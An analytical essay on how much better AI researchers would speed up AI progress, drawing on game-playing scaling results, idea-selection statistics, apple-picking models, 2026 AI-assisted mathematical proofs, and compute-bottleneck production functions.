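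Neither scale measures how much better the stronger player's moves are. A task measured in physical units is more informative about this. Thompson and colleagues found that each tenfold increase in the US weather service's computing power was associated with a drop of about a third of a degree Fahrenheit in the error of its three-day temperature forecasts. The error fell from 5.8 degrees in 1972 to 3.0 in 2017. A degree is the same size at either end of that range, so no conversion to odds would make these returns proportional. This is better evidence of steeply diminishing returns than any chess rating, although it concerns computing power rather than the ability of the forecasters who design the models.

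### The best of many ideas

Jones noticed that his Hex results match those of a simple game. Each player draws as many random numbers as they have units of compute, and whoever holds the highest number wins. If one player draws 200 numbers and the other 100, each of the 300 is equally likely to be the highest, so the first player wins two-thirds of the time. Jones suggested that a Hex program might have a pool of strategies proportional to its compute, but he accepted that the match could be a coincidence.

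In this game, the odds of winning are proportional to the number of draws whatever distribution the numbers come from, but the size of the highest number depends on the distribution. In research, the size is usually what matters, because a company wants the most valuable idea it can find, not just one that beats a rival's.

Suppose a researcher has n ideas, tests them all and keeps the best, and that their values follow a normal distribution. The best idea will lie near the level that only one idea in n exceeds. At x SDs above the mean, the share of ideas that are better still falls roughly as e^(−x²/2). Setting this equal to 1/n gives

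x ≈ √(2 ln n)

The value of the best idea therefore grows only with the square root of the logarithm of n, which is slower than logarithmic growth. This approximation is too high for small n. *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* gives a closer one, (0.2069 ln(ln n) + 0.942)⁴, which is used for the middle column below.

The last column is for a heavy-tailed distribution instead, in which ideas twice as valuable are always a quarter as common. The best of n ideas is then typically worth about √n times the least valuable idea.

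| Number of ideas | Best idea, normal distribution (SDs above the mean) | Best idea, heavy tail (multiple of the least valuable) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 32 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 | 1,000 |

Whether the quality of ideas follows a normal or a heavy-tailed distribution, a researcher with 1,000 ideas will have a better best idea than one with 100 ten times out of eleven. With the normal distribution, the winning idea is only slightly better, at 3.2 SDs above the mean instead of 2.5. With the heavy-tailed one, it is worth about three times as much. People who disagree about the returns to searching for research ideas may be assuming different distributions, and game results can't show which one applies to machine learning.

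A better researcher may also have better ideas on average, not just more of them. Raising the average quality by one standard deviation raises the quality of the best idea by the same amount, however many ideas there are. Matching that gain with more ideas alone gets harder as the number of ideas grows. Someone with 10 ideas would need about 110, someone with 100 would need about 2,600, and someone with 1,000 would need about 50,000.

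Braun found a similar pattern in chess. A small network trained to imitate a larger one was 176 points weaker when both made 25 searches per move, and 258 points weaker when both made 250. Another small network, with a thirteenth of its teacher's parameters, needed 850 searches to play as well as the teacher did with 64. In Hex, Jones found that a player with ten times the training compute could reach the same rating with about a fifteenth of the search.

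A researcher usually can't test every idea, and must pick a few by judgement. Under the normal distribution, the expected value of the idea picked is the figure in the middle column multiplied by the correlation between the researcher's judgement and the ideas' true values. A researcher with a correlation of 0.3 who picks from 1,000 ideas does about as well as one with a correlation of 0.6 who picks from 12. In this case, doubling the correlation has the same effect as having about 80 times as many ideas. But a correlation can't exceed 1, so someone already at 0.6 could gain at most another two-thirds from better judgement. Any further gain would have to come from more ideas or better ones.

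All of these calculations treat ideas as independent draws. Real researchers refine and combine their earlier ideas, so a long search can do better than the table implies.

### Could Carlsen catch up by studying?

Kokotajlo and Lifland use chess to argue that some levels of performance are unreachable without a better mind. They write that Carlsen would never be as good as the best engines, even if he studied for billions of years. They raise this in a disagreement with the researcher Tom Davidson over how quickly AI software improves with research effort. Davidson mainly measures how much less compute new algorithms need to match the performance of old ones. Kokotajlo and Lifland would also ask how much more compute the old algorithms would need to match the new ones. That amount could be far larger, or infinite if old methods can't reach the new level. Davidson doubles his estimate to allow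 for this, but they think doubling is not enough.

Their claim about Carlsen is almost certainly right. TechSpot reports that every serious player now uses engines to prepare, so the best humans can study with superhuman programs at any hour. Stockfish is still rated nearly 800 points above Carlsen's peak. More study evidently can't give a human player the ability to examine enormous numbers of positions accurately within the time limit.

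But the argument depends on the time limit. Alan Turing wrote a chess algorithm before any machine could run it, and worked out its moves by hand in 15 to 30 minutes each. Given enough paper, Carlsen could in principle do the same with Stockfish's code and play exactly as well as Stockfish, but it would take him a very long time. For comparison, Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second, and a person who spent one minute on each would need about 380 years to repeat one second of its work.

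Carlsen is therefore limited by how well a human can play in a few hours, not by moves that no human could ever find. This limit still matters for researcher quality, which measures progress per unit of time. An AI researcher could make more progress in a given time than any human could, however well trained. But people with more time might still make the same discoveries. Human researchers can also use computers to calculate, which Carlsen can't do during a game.

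An engine also doesn't have to be better than humans at everything to beat them. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* argues that humans still understand some positions better than Stockfish does. Similarly, an AI researcher could outperform the best human overall but still have weaknesses that a human colleague would notice.

### How far research resembles a game

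In a game, a slight advantage on each of forty moves can decide the result almost every time, and the winner gets the full point even if the loser played nearly as well. Research rarely works like this. If one training method is 1 percent more efficient than another, a test may reliably show that it is better, but the company that uses it saves only 1 percent. A large difference in the odds of winning can therefore correspond to a small difference in the value of the work, so power laws in games don't imply power laws in research output.

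The flattening of chess ratings is also a poor guide to returns in AI research. Part of the flattening comes from draws, which become more common as both sides approach perfect play, and a research field with much room for improvement may have no equivalent.

Feedback is a more serious difference. Braun's network learned from 3.25 million games against itself, nearly all with a definite result that took almost no effort to obtain. The project suffered when the feedback was worse. An earlier version of the program stopped very long games before they ended and recorded a shallow search's estimate of who was winning. At worst, more than a third of the training positions carried such an estimate. The network became worse at finishing games it should have won, so more games ran too long, and the training data deteriorated further. On another occasion, the system judged a new network by how well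 it fitted stored games instead of by playing matches, and replaced the existing network with one about 270 points weaker.

Machine learning researchers face such problems constantly, because a small trial gives only an estimate of how an idea will perform in a full-sized model. Kokotajlo and Lifland concede that it seems very hard to get correct answers for training AI systems on tasks such as predicting which research will matter, and that this could be a major obstacle. The game results show that large gains above the human maximum are possible when a program can practise millions of times against an exact standard. They are much weaker evidence about how far research taste can improve without such a standard.

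Even the people who improve chess programs depend on tests that are easy to repeat. *Chessformer* (2026) reports that the Stockfish project tries more than 10,000 possible improvements a year on thousands of processor cores, and that 14 months of this added about 46 rating points. A new network design added over 100 points to a rival program, Leela Chess Zero, with a network of about the same size. So even hundreds of points above the best human, one good design can still be worth more than a year of small improvements. But the Stockfish developers say that measuring a difference at this level typically takes tens of thousands of games. A chess project can play that many games for each candidate, but an AI company can't train tens of thousands of full-sized models to test one idea.

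## Whether a mind beyond all earlier ones finds discoveries that others missed

Researchers can make each discovery only once, and humans have had a long time to make the ones that are easy for them. The first researcher abler than every human might find many discoveries that are easy for it but were too hard for everyone before it. If so, the first step in quality above the human maximum could be worth more than any step below it, and forecasts that extend the trend among human researchers would be too low.

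### The argument and Davidson's reply

A reader put this argument to Davidson in the discussion of *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025), which he wrote with Tom Houlden. The reader imagined a clever person who could memorise and understand the whole internet. This person would approach every field from a direction that no human or group of humans had tried, and might easily make discoveries that look nearly impossible to everyone else. The rate at which ordinary researchers have met diminishing returns would then be a poor guide to that person's progress in the first year. The reader added that this could happen repeatedly, because each new AI system that becomes the most intelligent mind in the world might find its own easy discoveries.

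Davidson agreed that more capable AI researchers would probably drive most of the progress. His model converts ability into an equivalent number of researchers. If one more standard deviation (SD) of ability helps as much as tripling the staff, and tripling the staff makes progress 1.5 times as fast, he assumes that each further SD also multiplies the pace by 1.5. He accepts that no number of average researchers could match a genius, and uses the conversion only to apply the same factor to higher levels of ability.

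At his median settings, ten times the effective training compute makes an AI researcher about four times as productive. When he recalculated this from Kokotajlo and Lifland's survey and one of Greenblatt's estimates, he got a factor of only 2.2. A thousandfold increase in compute would therefore yield a 64-fold gain under the first figure and an 11-fold gain under the second. The uncertainty about the ordinary curve is large even without a bonus for discoveries that others missed.

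Davidson thought the argument would probably raise his estimate, and suggested looking for the effect among humans. Researchers nearer the top have fewer rivals who could have made their discoveries first, so the step from tenth best to best might be worth as much as the step from median to best. The closest evidence is the AI Futures Model survey of twelve people, whose answers implied that an SD is worth about the same near the top as lower down. But the best human is usually only slightly more able than the next few, and so can make few discoveries that they could not. An AI system three SDs above the best human could make far more discoveries that no human could, so human data hardly test the argument.

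### Apples at different heights

Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, treat possible improvements as apples on a tree. People can reach every apple up to height 1 but pick slowly. A robot, standing for an AI system, picks faster but reaches only to height λ. Let x_H and x_A be the spending on people and robots, and r_H and r_A the rates at which they find apples. If the apples grow evenly up the tree,

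share of apples remaining = λe^(−r_H x_H − r_A x_A) + (1 − λ)e^(−r_H x_H)

The first term covers the low apples, which both robots and people can pick, and the second covers the apples that only people can reach. Spending more on robots shrinks the first term towards zero but doesn't change the second, so robots make quick progress and then stall.

Cunningham and Shetty think AI systems behaved like this in early 2026. On well-studied problems, a system could contribute between a week and a month of professional work, but running it again added little. In one project, an AI agent tried about 700 changes to a training program in two days, kept about 20, and made training about 11 percent faster. On a similar task, a single human idea, the Muon training method, had cut training time by 21 percent.

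The model also allows a robot to reach higher than people. Suppose people can reach 10 units up the tree, 100 apples originally grew at each unit, and people have picked 90 percent of those within reach. A robot picks a quarter of the remaining apples within its reach every month. (The numbers are invented.)

| Increase in the robot's reach | Apples this adds | Extra apples picked in month 1 | Extra apples picked in month 13 |
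|---|---|---|---|
| From 9 to 10 units | 10 | 2.5 | 0.1 |
| From 10 to 11 units | 100 | 25 | 0.8 |

The unit of reach just above the human maximum yields ten times as many apples as the unit just below it, but almost none after a year of picking. Raising the robots' reach to 12 units would bring another 25 apples in the first month, so the large gains continue only if their reach keeps increasing.

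The jump is sudden because everyone in the example can reach equally high. In reality, few researchers can work near the top of the human range, so more discoveries should remain there. Returns would then start to rise before the human maximum, as Davidson guessed. The example also assumes that the tree is as full above 10 units as it originally was below. If only 10 apples grew at each higher unit, the first unit above the human maximum would be worth no more than the last one below it.

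Cunningham and Shetty extend the model to AI research by letting the robot grow as it picks. Growth sustains itself if the number of apples per unit of height, multiplied by the height gained per apple, is more than 1. In the example, each unit of height gives the robot access to 100 new apples. If 80 apples make it one unit taller, a gain of one unit leads to a gain of 1.25 units, and then to one of about 1.56. If it takes 125 apples, the gains shrink to 0.8 and then 0.64, and the robot never grows more than five units in total. Cunningham and Shetty present this as a proof of concept. The result depends on how many discoveries in AI research lie just beyond human reach, which nobody knows.

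### Capability and efficiency

In many economic models of research, enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. Tadepalli (2026) points out in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that, under this assumption, some number of first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. He finds this implausible and distinguishes two kinds of AI progress. Capability is the share of AI research tasks that AI systems can do at all. Efficiency is how much research they do on those tasks per unit of computing power.

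Neither can replace the other in his model, because research needs all the tasks. How badly a shortage on one task holds back the rest depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which Tadepalli sets at 0.61. If AI systems can do a share α of the tasks, then even with unlimited efficiency

research output ≤ (1 − α)^(−1/(1−σ)) × what the human staff could do alone

The limit is about six times the human output when AI systems can do half the tasks, and about 370 times when they can do 90 percent. Even if AI systems could do nearly every task, total research could at most double if the company's computers supplied only as much labour as its human staff.

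A software intelligence explosion needs both efficiency and capability to improve fast enough. In Tadepalli's central estimate, each doubling of all the research done so far brings 1.07 doublings of efficiency, barely above the 1 that an explosion requires. For capability, the figure is 3.45. When he varied the inputs across the published evidence, both improved fast enough in 49 percent of simulations, and efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80 percent.

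Tadepalli's model can barely represent discoveries that earlier minds missed, because it measures capability only on tasks that humans can do. It treats an AI system that chooses research directions better than any human as more efficient at that task, as if the system had done ordinary work with fewer resources. Tadepalli acknowledges that this leaves out an explosion driven by superhuman research taste. He also assumes that quantity can replace quality within each task, though he rejects that assumption for research as a whole. Cunningham and Shetty's model has the opposite gap, since its robots can surpass people but are always plentiful.

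### Ideas that get harder to find

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues, 2020) found that in many fields, a given amount of research effort brings less progress than it used to. Thorstad's figure of an eighteenfold fall in semiconductor research productivity comes from this paper. Tadepalli gives examples from AI of gains that researchers have already made and can't make again, such as removing duplicate text from training data and correcting the balance between model size and data.

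In *Scientific stagnation*, Gwern quotes a similar calculation by another economist, Benjamin Jones. The number of Americans in research and other knowledge-producing work grew about 19-fold over the twentieth century, while productivity grew about sixfold. The average research worker therefore contributed roughly a third as much in 2000 as in 1900.

These declines may have occurred because people have used up the easy ideas, or because researchers must learn more before they can contribute, the cause Benjamin Jones stresses. He estimates that great scientists and inventors typically began active research at 23 at the start of the twentieth century and at 31 by the end. An AI system that has already absorbed the literature largely avoids this longer training, but it still faces the shortage of easy ideas. Gwern suggests that even if human science is levelling off, a different kind of mind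 might begin a new period of rapid progress before its progress levelled off too.

Quality can matter just as much when returns fall over time, as with the good angler at Thorstad's depleted pond. Suppose two robots with reaches of 10 and 11 units each pick from their own copy of the tree. They pick 25 and 50 apples in the first month, and 0.8 and 1.6 in the thirteenth. The taller robot still picks twice as many, although both have nearly run out. Multiplying the first month's harvest by twelve would greatly overestimate what either robot picks in a year.

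### Overlooked or out of reach: the unit distance problem

In 2026, AI systems solved several problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. The solutions support the argument directly if the problems were easy for the AI systems and beyond any human. If humans could have solved them but hadn't tried the right approach, the solutions support the weaker claim that a different kind of mind finds what others overlook.

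The unit distance problem is to find how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Paul Erdős conjectured in 1946 that this number grows only slightly faster than n. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model constructed sets of points with more such pairs than the conjecture allows. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) simplifies the proof and adds reflections on it. The simplified version gives at least n^(1+ε) pairs, where ε is about 6 × 10⁻³⁸, which is tiny but enough to refute the conjecture.

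One of the nine, Thomas Bloom, explained why people had missed it. A good mathematician would have had to spend serious time on the problem, try to disprove what Erdős believed, expect something to come of extending Erdős's construction to other number systems, and know the relevant specialised number theory. For illustration, if one in ten mathematicians met each condition, independently of the others, only one in 10,000 would meet all four. Another of the nine, Jacob Tsimerman, had tried to build a counterexample. He thought of using a sequence of number systems of increasing degree, the kind that eventually worked, but found it a "very scary dynamic".

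Melanie Matchett Wood believes that a group with the nine authors' expertise would have found a counterexample if they had spent as long looking for one as they did studying the AI proof. They had no particular reason to look. Noga Alon puts more weight on the many excellent researchers who had tried and failed. Tsimerman warns that people are always tempted to call a proof obvious once it is finished.

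A second AI system's result supports Wood's view. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) reports that a multi-agent system built on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro arrived at the same central approach after 15 rounds of exploration, without internet access. Its operators already knew that a counterexample existed, so they had more reason to expect success than earlier attempts did. Still, if a publicly available model could find the approach with enough attempts, OpenAI's model was probably not the only mind able to find it.

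Timothy Gowers, also among the nine, proposed one scale for discoveries that were "overlooked" and those that were "out of reach". He measures a proof's difficulty by the shortest series of hints that would let an expert reconstruct it. If the hints contain k bits of information and the expert then needs time t, the difficulty is roughly 2^k + t, because an expert without the hints could try every possible series. Ten bits mean about a thousand attempts, and forty mean about a trillion. Gowers guessed that the unit distance disproof needed fairly short hints, such as "look for a counterexample". He thought an earlier human proof about a related problem, by Larry Guth and Nets Katz, would have needed considerably longer ones, which would make it a harder discovery than the disproof.

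### The later proofs

The Jacobian conjecture is the claim that if a polynomial map can be reversed near every point, it can be reversed as a whole. In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample found with the AI model Claude Fable, and Fortune (2026) reported that others had verified it by the next morning. The formula takes three lines, and a short calculation shows that it sends three different points to the same place. Terence Tao thought a brute-force search was very unlikely to find it, because about 1,300 coefficients have to cancel at once (*A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, 2026).

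Mathematicians later explained most of the apparent miracle. The map comes from multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one. A typical cubic polynomial splits into such a pair in three ways, so the product doesn't determine the pair. Tao still had no completely satisfactory geometric explanation for one step. The explanation relies mostly on old and fairly simple mathematics, so humans can understand the example. It is unclear how many hints a human would have needed to find it.

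Inattention is a less likely reason that humans had not proved the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies limits on how well efficient algorithms can approximate many problems. Specialists had worked on it directly for more than twenty years before OpenAI released an AI proof in October. Scott Aaronson reported in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that one of them, Dana Moshkovitz, said the proof introduces a completely new construction. The earlier unit distance disproof relied heavily on ideas already in the literature. A new construction is better evidence that an AI can make discoveries beyond human ability, although humans might have found this one eventually.

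The Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers, was not an overlooked problem, since mathematicians had tried to prove it for 167 years. In August, Scientific American covered a partial result by Claude, which had tried 650 ideas that failed and used 60 copies of itself to vet its approaches. The mathematician James Maynard saw no way for those approaches to reach the full hypothesis. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that an AI system proved a weaker form, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, in October, and that human experts could explain the argument. On November 20, Alpöge announced that he and Claude had found a proof of the full hypothesis.

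That proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, notes that this is probably more Lean than humans have ever written, and that independent mathematicians verified the proof the next day. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, reports that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version ran to more than 250,000 pages. McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, quotes Alpöge as saying that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end, and the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true".

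This proof is the strongest case for a discovery beyond human reach, but its length doesn't establish that Claude's ideas were better than a human's. Someone writing 200 lines a day would need more than 230 years to type it, but a thousand people who knew what to write could do it in three months. Speed, memory and sheer numbers may therefore account for much of the achievement, and there may still be a short proof that humans could have found.

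De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof should give people understanding and that this one doesn't. Their objection is serious for mathematics but matters less for the returns to AI research, because a training method that halves the cost of a model does so whether or not anyone knows why it works.

The results also came in bursts, as Cunningham and Shetty's model predicts. In August OpenAI's model solved ten major open problems. Noam Brown of OpenAI, quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, said the company had tried other major problems without success. Hundreds more solutions followed in October, according to De Toffoli and Duede. Better models, more computing power and more attempts could all have contributed, so we can't tell from the sequence how much came from greater reach.

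Discoveries can also lead to other discoveries, which the apple-picking model leaves out. In *Dispatches from the possibly last days of human relevance*, Aaronson describes another counterexample, inspired by the unit distance disproof. Humans built it almost entirely themselves, and one of them was Will Sawin, who was also one of the nine. If this happens often, the second year of picking could be much better than the example suggests.

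How good a guide mathematics is to AI research depends partly on how thoroughly humans have searched each field. Mathematicians have worked on some of these problems for generations, whereas machine learning is young and its methods change quickly. If people had picked only half the apples within their reach, instead of 90 percent, the first unit above the human maximum would yield twice as much as the last unit below it, not ten times as much. A more capable AI researcher might still make rapid progress in machine learning, but more of that progress would come from discoveries that good human researchers would soon have made.

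## How much a better researcher gains when experiments are limited

AI researchers usually have to train a model to test an idea, and a company has a limited number of chips for this. If experiments are the scarce input, a researcher ten times better than the best human might achieve much less than ten times as much. People on both sides of this dispute have used economists' standard formula for combining a scarce input with a plentiful one.

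### The formula and its cap

The formula is the constant-elasticity production function. For AI research it reads

Y = [a × C^ρ + (1 − a) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Y is the pace of software progress, C is experiment compute, and L is cognitive labour, meaning all the thinking and coding that researchers do. All three equal 1 today. The weight a, between 0 and 1, sets how much compute matters compared with labour at today's levels. The substitution parameter ρ sets how well one input replaces the other, and the elasticity of substitution is σ = 1/(1 − ρ).

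Suppose labour grows without limit while compute stays the same. If ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks towards zero. With ρ = −0.4, for example, it falls from 1 to 0.40 when labour grows tenfold and to 0.06 when labour grows a thousandfold. In the end only the compute term is left, so

maximum Y = a^(1/ρ) × C

With equal weights and ρ = −0.4, the maximum is 0.5^(−2.5), or about 5.7 times today's pace. The next table gives results for other values of ρ, again with equal weights.

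| ρ | σ | Pace with 10 times the labour | Pace with 1,000 times the labour | Cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 3.0 | 18 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 32 | none |

The choice of ρ makes little difference when labour increases tenfold, but a large difference when it increases a thousandfold. The weight *a* also matters. Ho and Whitfill, in an essay for Epoch AI, guess that about two-thirds of research spending goes on compute, which in a competitive market would give *a* the same value. With that weight and ρ = −0.4, the cap falls from 5.7 to 2.8.

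### Where quality enters the formula

A researcher who writes and debugs code ten times as fast supplies ten times the labour, so L becomes 10L and the cap stays at 5.7. If the researcher instead chooses experiments that each teach ten times as much, they get from one chip what others get from ten, so C becomes 10C and the cap rises to 57. Most of the disagreement about experiment compute and researcher quality is about which of these happens.

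The table shows how much progress speeds up when researchers become ten times better, with equal weights and ρ = −0.4.

| What tenfold quality does | With today's labour | With 100 times today's labour | With unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds labour | 2.4 times | 1.2 times | no gain |
| Multiplies compute | 2.4 times | 6.3 times | 10 times |
| Does both | 10 times | 10 times | 10 times |

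With today's labour, the first two rows give the same result. A researcher whose experiments are ten times as informative soon runs short of people to carry them out, and one who codes ten times as fast soon runs short of chips. The results differ once AI systems have made coding labour plentiful, which most forecasters expect to happen before they surpass the best human researchers.

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) uses the third row, multiplying research taste by what coding and compute jointly produce. In this model, better coding alone can speed up research at most about fifteenfold, but ten times the taste would raise that limit to 150. The multiplication is an assumption of the model, so the model's output can't be evidence for it.

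The same assumption can determine whether a software intelligence explosion appears possible. Ho and Whitfill estimate r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when research input doubles once. An explosion needs r above 1, and *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) gives their central estimates as between 1.2 and 1.9 in three fields of AI. But if compute is fixed and has two-thirds of the weight, Ho and Whitfill would divide r by three even with ρ = 0, which takes every estimate below 1. That division assumes better AI systems add only labour. If they also increased how much is learned from each experiment in the same proportion, r would keep its original value.

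### Estimates borrowed from factories

The value of −0.4 comes from a study of US manufacturing, cited by Epoch AI, in which the economists Oberfield and Raval put the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital at 0.7. Epoch AI said it knew of no good estimate for AI research, but argued that an elasticity this low would end a software intelligence explosion before efficiency had improved tenfold.

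Tom Davidson replied in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* Economists' estimates of ρ, he was told, range from −1.2 to −0.15, which implies caps from about 2 to 100. He gives several reasons to expect a value closer to zero in AI research:

- The estimates describe what happens when a factory gets more workers, never better or faster-thinking ones.
- Most of them cover short periods. A factory that suddenly doubles its staff has people getting in each other's way, but over the years it reorganises to make use of them. Fast AI researchers might reorganise their work in days or weeks.
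- A washing-machine factory has no equivalent of trying an idea on a small model first.
- Research needs experiments, and compute is only the means of running them. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of the same capability.

Davidson also finds a cap below 10 implausible, after discussing with AI researchers what they could do with abundant labour, and infers from this that ρ most likely lies between −0.2 and 0. Anyone who doubts his view of the cap therefore has no reason to accept his estimate of ρ. The first point in the list is much stronger, because a study of how many workers a machine needs doesn't measure what a better engineer could do with it.

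His point about efficiency also shows a limit of the production function, which, as *Modeling a constant compute automated AI R&D process* explains, describes a single period. Ideas found in one period make the same chips more productive in the next, so a low cap on today's pace doesn't by itself determine whether progress accelerates over time.

But the extra experiments are useful only if they can stay the same size. If a company has to test ideas on models close in size to its best one, and its best model keeps growing, better algorithms reduce the compute needed for the experiments and the main training run by the same proportion. The number of useful experiments then stays the same.

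### Estimates from AI companies

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They had 27 observations, each for one company in one year. Computing power became far cheaper relative to salaries over that decade. A company that can easily replace labour with compute should respond by using much more compute per employee, and one that can't should respond only a little. If the companies minimise their costs, the formula implies

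ln(compute per employee) = σ × ln(wage ÷ price of compute) + constant

Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour at 2.58. At that value, a tenfold fall in the relative price of compute goes with a 380-fold rise in compute per employee. If the elasticity is above 1, enough labour can make up for any shortage of compute, so limited compute does not cap research output.

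They then replaced compute with the number of near-frontier experiments, which they measured as research compute divided by the compute used to train the company's models that year. Experiments of that size became more expensive relative to salaries because models grew faster than chips got cheaper. The estimate of σ dropped to −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra labour achieves nothing without extra experiments.

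| Data or method | σ, total research compute | σ, near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Compute price adjusted for better algorithms | 0.89 | −0.13 |

Whitfill and Wu describe the results of these checks as qualitatively similar, but the 0.89 is on the other side of 1. With equal weights, it implies a cap of roughly 300. However, the estimate is only about one standard error below 1, so it is also compatible with no cap.

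The right-hand column is less reliable than its consistency suggests. Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, the ratio a news outlet had reported for OpenAI in 2024. Under that assumption, the number of near-frontier experiments is constant, so the data provide little evidence about the effect of changing it. They acknowledge that this estimate "could be badly wrong".

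The left-hand column is based on better data, though it also uses the assumed ratio. It does not account for the possibility that experiments have to grow along with models. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* calls the evidence on compute mixed because nobody knows whether experiments have to grow this way.

Neither column measures quality, because Whitfill and Wu counted employees and treated them as alike. Even a perfect estimate would therefore apply only to the first row of the table on tenfold quality. Ho and Whitfill ask whether making researchers twice as smart is as good as having twice as many of them, and say there is very little data on it.

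### What researchers expect

Forethought interviewed five AI researchers in March 2024, and Kokotajlo and Lifland used their estimates. The researchers imagined having 900 times as much labour with no change in skill. Most named the time experiments take to run as the main constraint. One said experiments were already backlogged, so more labour would not help enormously. The table converts their estimates into multiples of the normal pace. The last column covers only the experimental part of a project.

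| Researcher | Overall pace of AI progress | Speed-up from better-designed experiments |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 to 3 times | 15 percent |
| 2 | about 3 times | less than from removing all bugs |
| 3 | 20 times | 2 to 4 times |
| 4 | 2.5 to 10 times | 2 to 5 times |
| 5 | 3 to 10 times | 10 to 15 percent |

The average from the five interviews, about fivefold, is close to the 4.8 that the formula gives for 900 times the labour at ρ = −0.4. But the researchers may have meant AI progress overall, and Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that software accounts for only about half of that. Software would then have to advance about ten times faster, which the formula gives at ρ = −0.2. The interviews therefore fit either Epoch AI's borrowed value or the lower end of Davidson's range, depending on whether the researchers meant software progress or AI progress overall.

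The last column is more relevant to quality, because better design increases how much researchers learn from each experiment. A 15 percent gain would raise the 5.7-fold cap only to 6.5-fold, while a fivefold gain would raise it to 28-fold. One researcher who expected little gain said that near-optimal design "isn't that much better than what competent researchers already do". Another argued that noise in experimental results limits how good anyone can become at choosing experiments.

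One researcher, however, thought that the value of experiments probably follows a power law, with a few experiments worth far more than the rest, and that the imagined workforce might run more of the best ones. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made a similar point in a remark quoted in Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*. He said that leading companies often find improvements worth about 1.2 times their compute, sometimes 2 times, and occasionally 10 times. About 13 of the 1.2-fold improvements, multiplied together, equal one tenfold improvement. A researcher who could tell in advance which experiments might yield a tenfold improvement would get far more from the same chips, though Amodei's remark doesn't establish that anyone can.

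Informal polls give a different view of how scarce compute is. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated that research would move at 40 percent of normal speed with a tenth of the compute, based on a Slack poll of six AI safety researchers. The poll's median answer was 60 percent, but they lowered it because safety research tends to need less compute than work at leading AI companies. The six researchers expected to progress only 1.18 times as fast with ten times as much compute. In a Twitter poll with 185 replies, the median answer for ten times the compute was between 1.2 and 2 times as fast.

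For comparison, equal weights and ρ = −0.4 predict 24 percent of normal speed with a tenth of the compute, and 2.4 times normal speed with ten times as much. The people polled evidently felt less constrained by compute. Solving the formula for its two unknowns using the two answers from the Slack poll gives a weight on compute of about 0.12 and a ρ of about −0.6, which imply a cap of nearly 40. If the six had said 50 percent instead of 60, the cap would have been 12. Guesses from six people are too rough to estimate these values reliably, but the calculation shows that a strongly negative ρ is compatible with a fairly high cap if compute has a small enough weight.

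### Ratios that no human organisation has reached

Davidson's broadest objection, which applies to every estimate of ρ, is that the underlying studies typically cover cases where the ratio of labour to capital varied by a factor of about two, whereas full automation could change it by many factors of ten. Nobody has tested the formula over such a range. In principle, unlimited labour could even replace compute entirely, by working through a neural network's arithmetic without a computer. This would be extremely slow, but it means the cap can't strictly hold at the extreme.

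Ryan Greenblatt illustrated the problem in a reply to Davidson. He imagined an AI company with today's compute and one employee, Bob, who has median ability and thinks ten times slower than a normal person. Bob could apply the formula with ρ = −0.4 and conclude that adding billions of superintelligent colleagues would make the company's progress only a few times faster. But existing companies, with ordinary human staff, already exceed Bob's pace by much more than a few times.

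Davidson answered that equal weights make sense only when neither input is very scarce. Bob can't use the chips he has, so he wouldn't pay for more, while real companies spend heavily on both chips and researchers. This answers the Bob example, but Greenblatt also had a historical argument. Compute for AI experiments grew by about eight orders of magnitude in 13 years, while human labour in leading-edge AI research grew by perhaps three or four. If compute were a poor substitute for labour, labour should have become so scarce by now that extra chips would be nearly useless.

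Davidson finds this persuasive against the simple formula, but less so against a version that counts near-frontier experiments, whose number has probably changed much less. He guesses that this number fell somewhat without the slowdown one would expect if such experiments were essential, but he isn't confident about how companies' compute grew.

These arguments weaken the case for a low cap, but they don't show that returns are high. If the human record is too narrow to support the formula's prediction at a thousand times today's labour, it can't support a more optimistic curve either. Returns could flatten sooner than the formula implies, for example if experiments must run one after another and each takes a fixed time.

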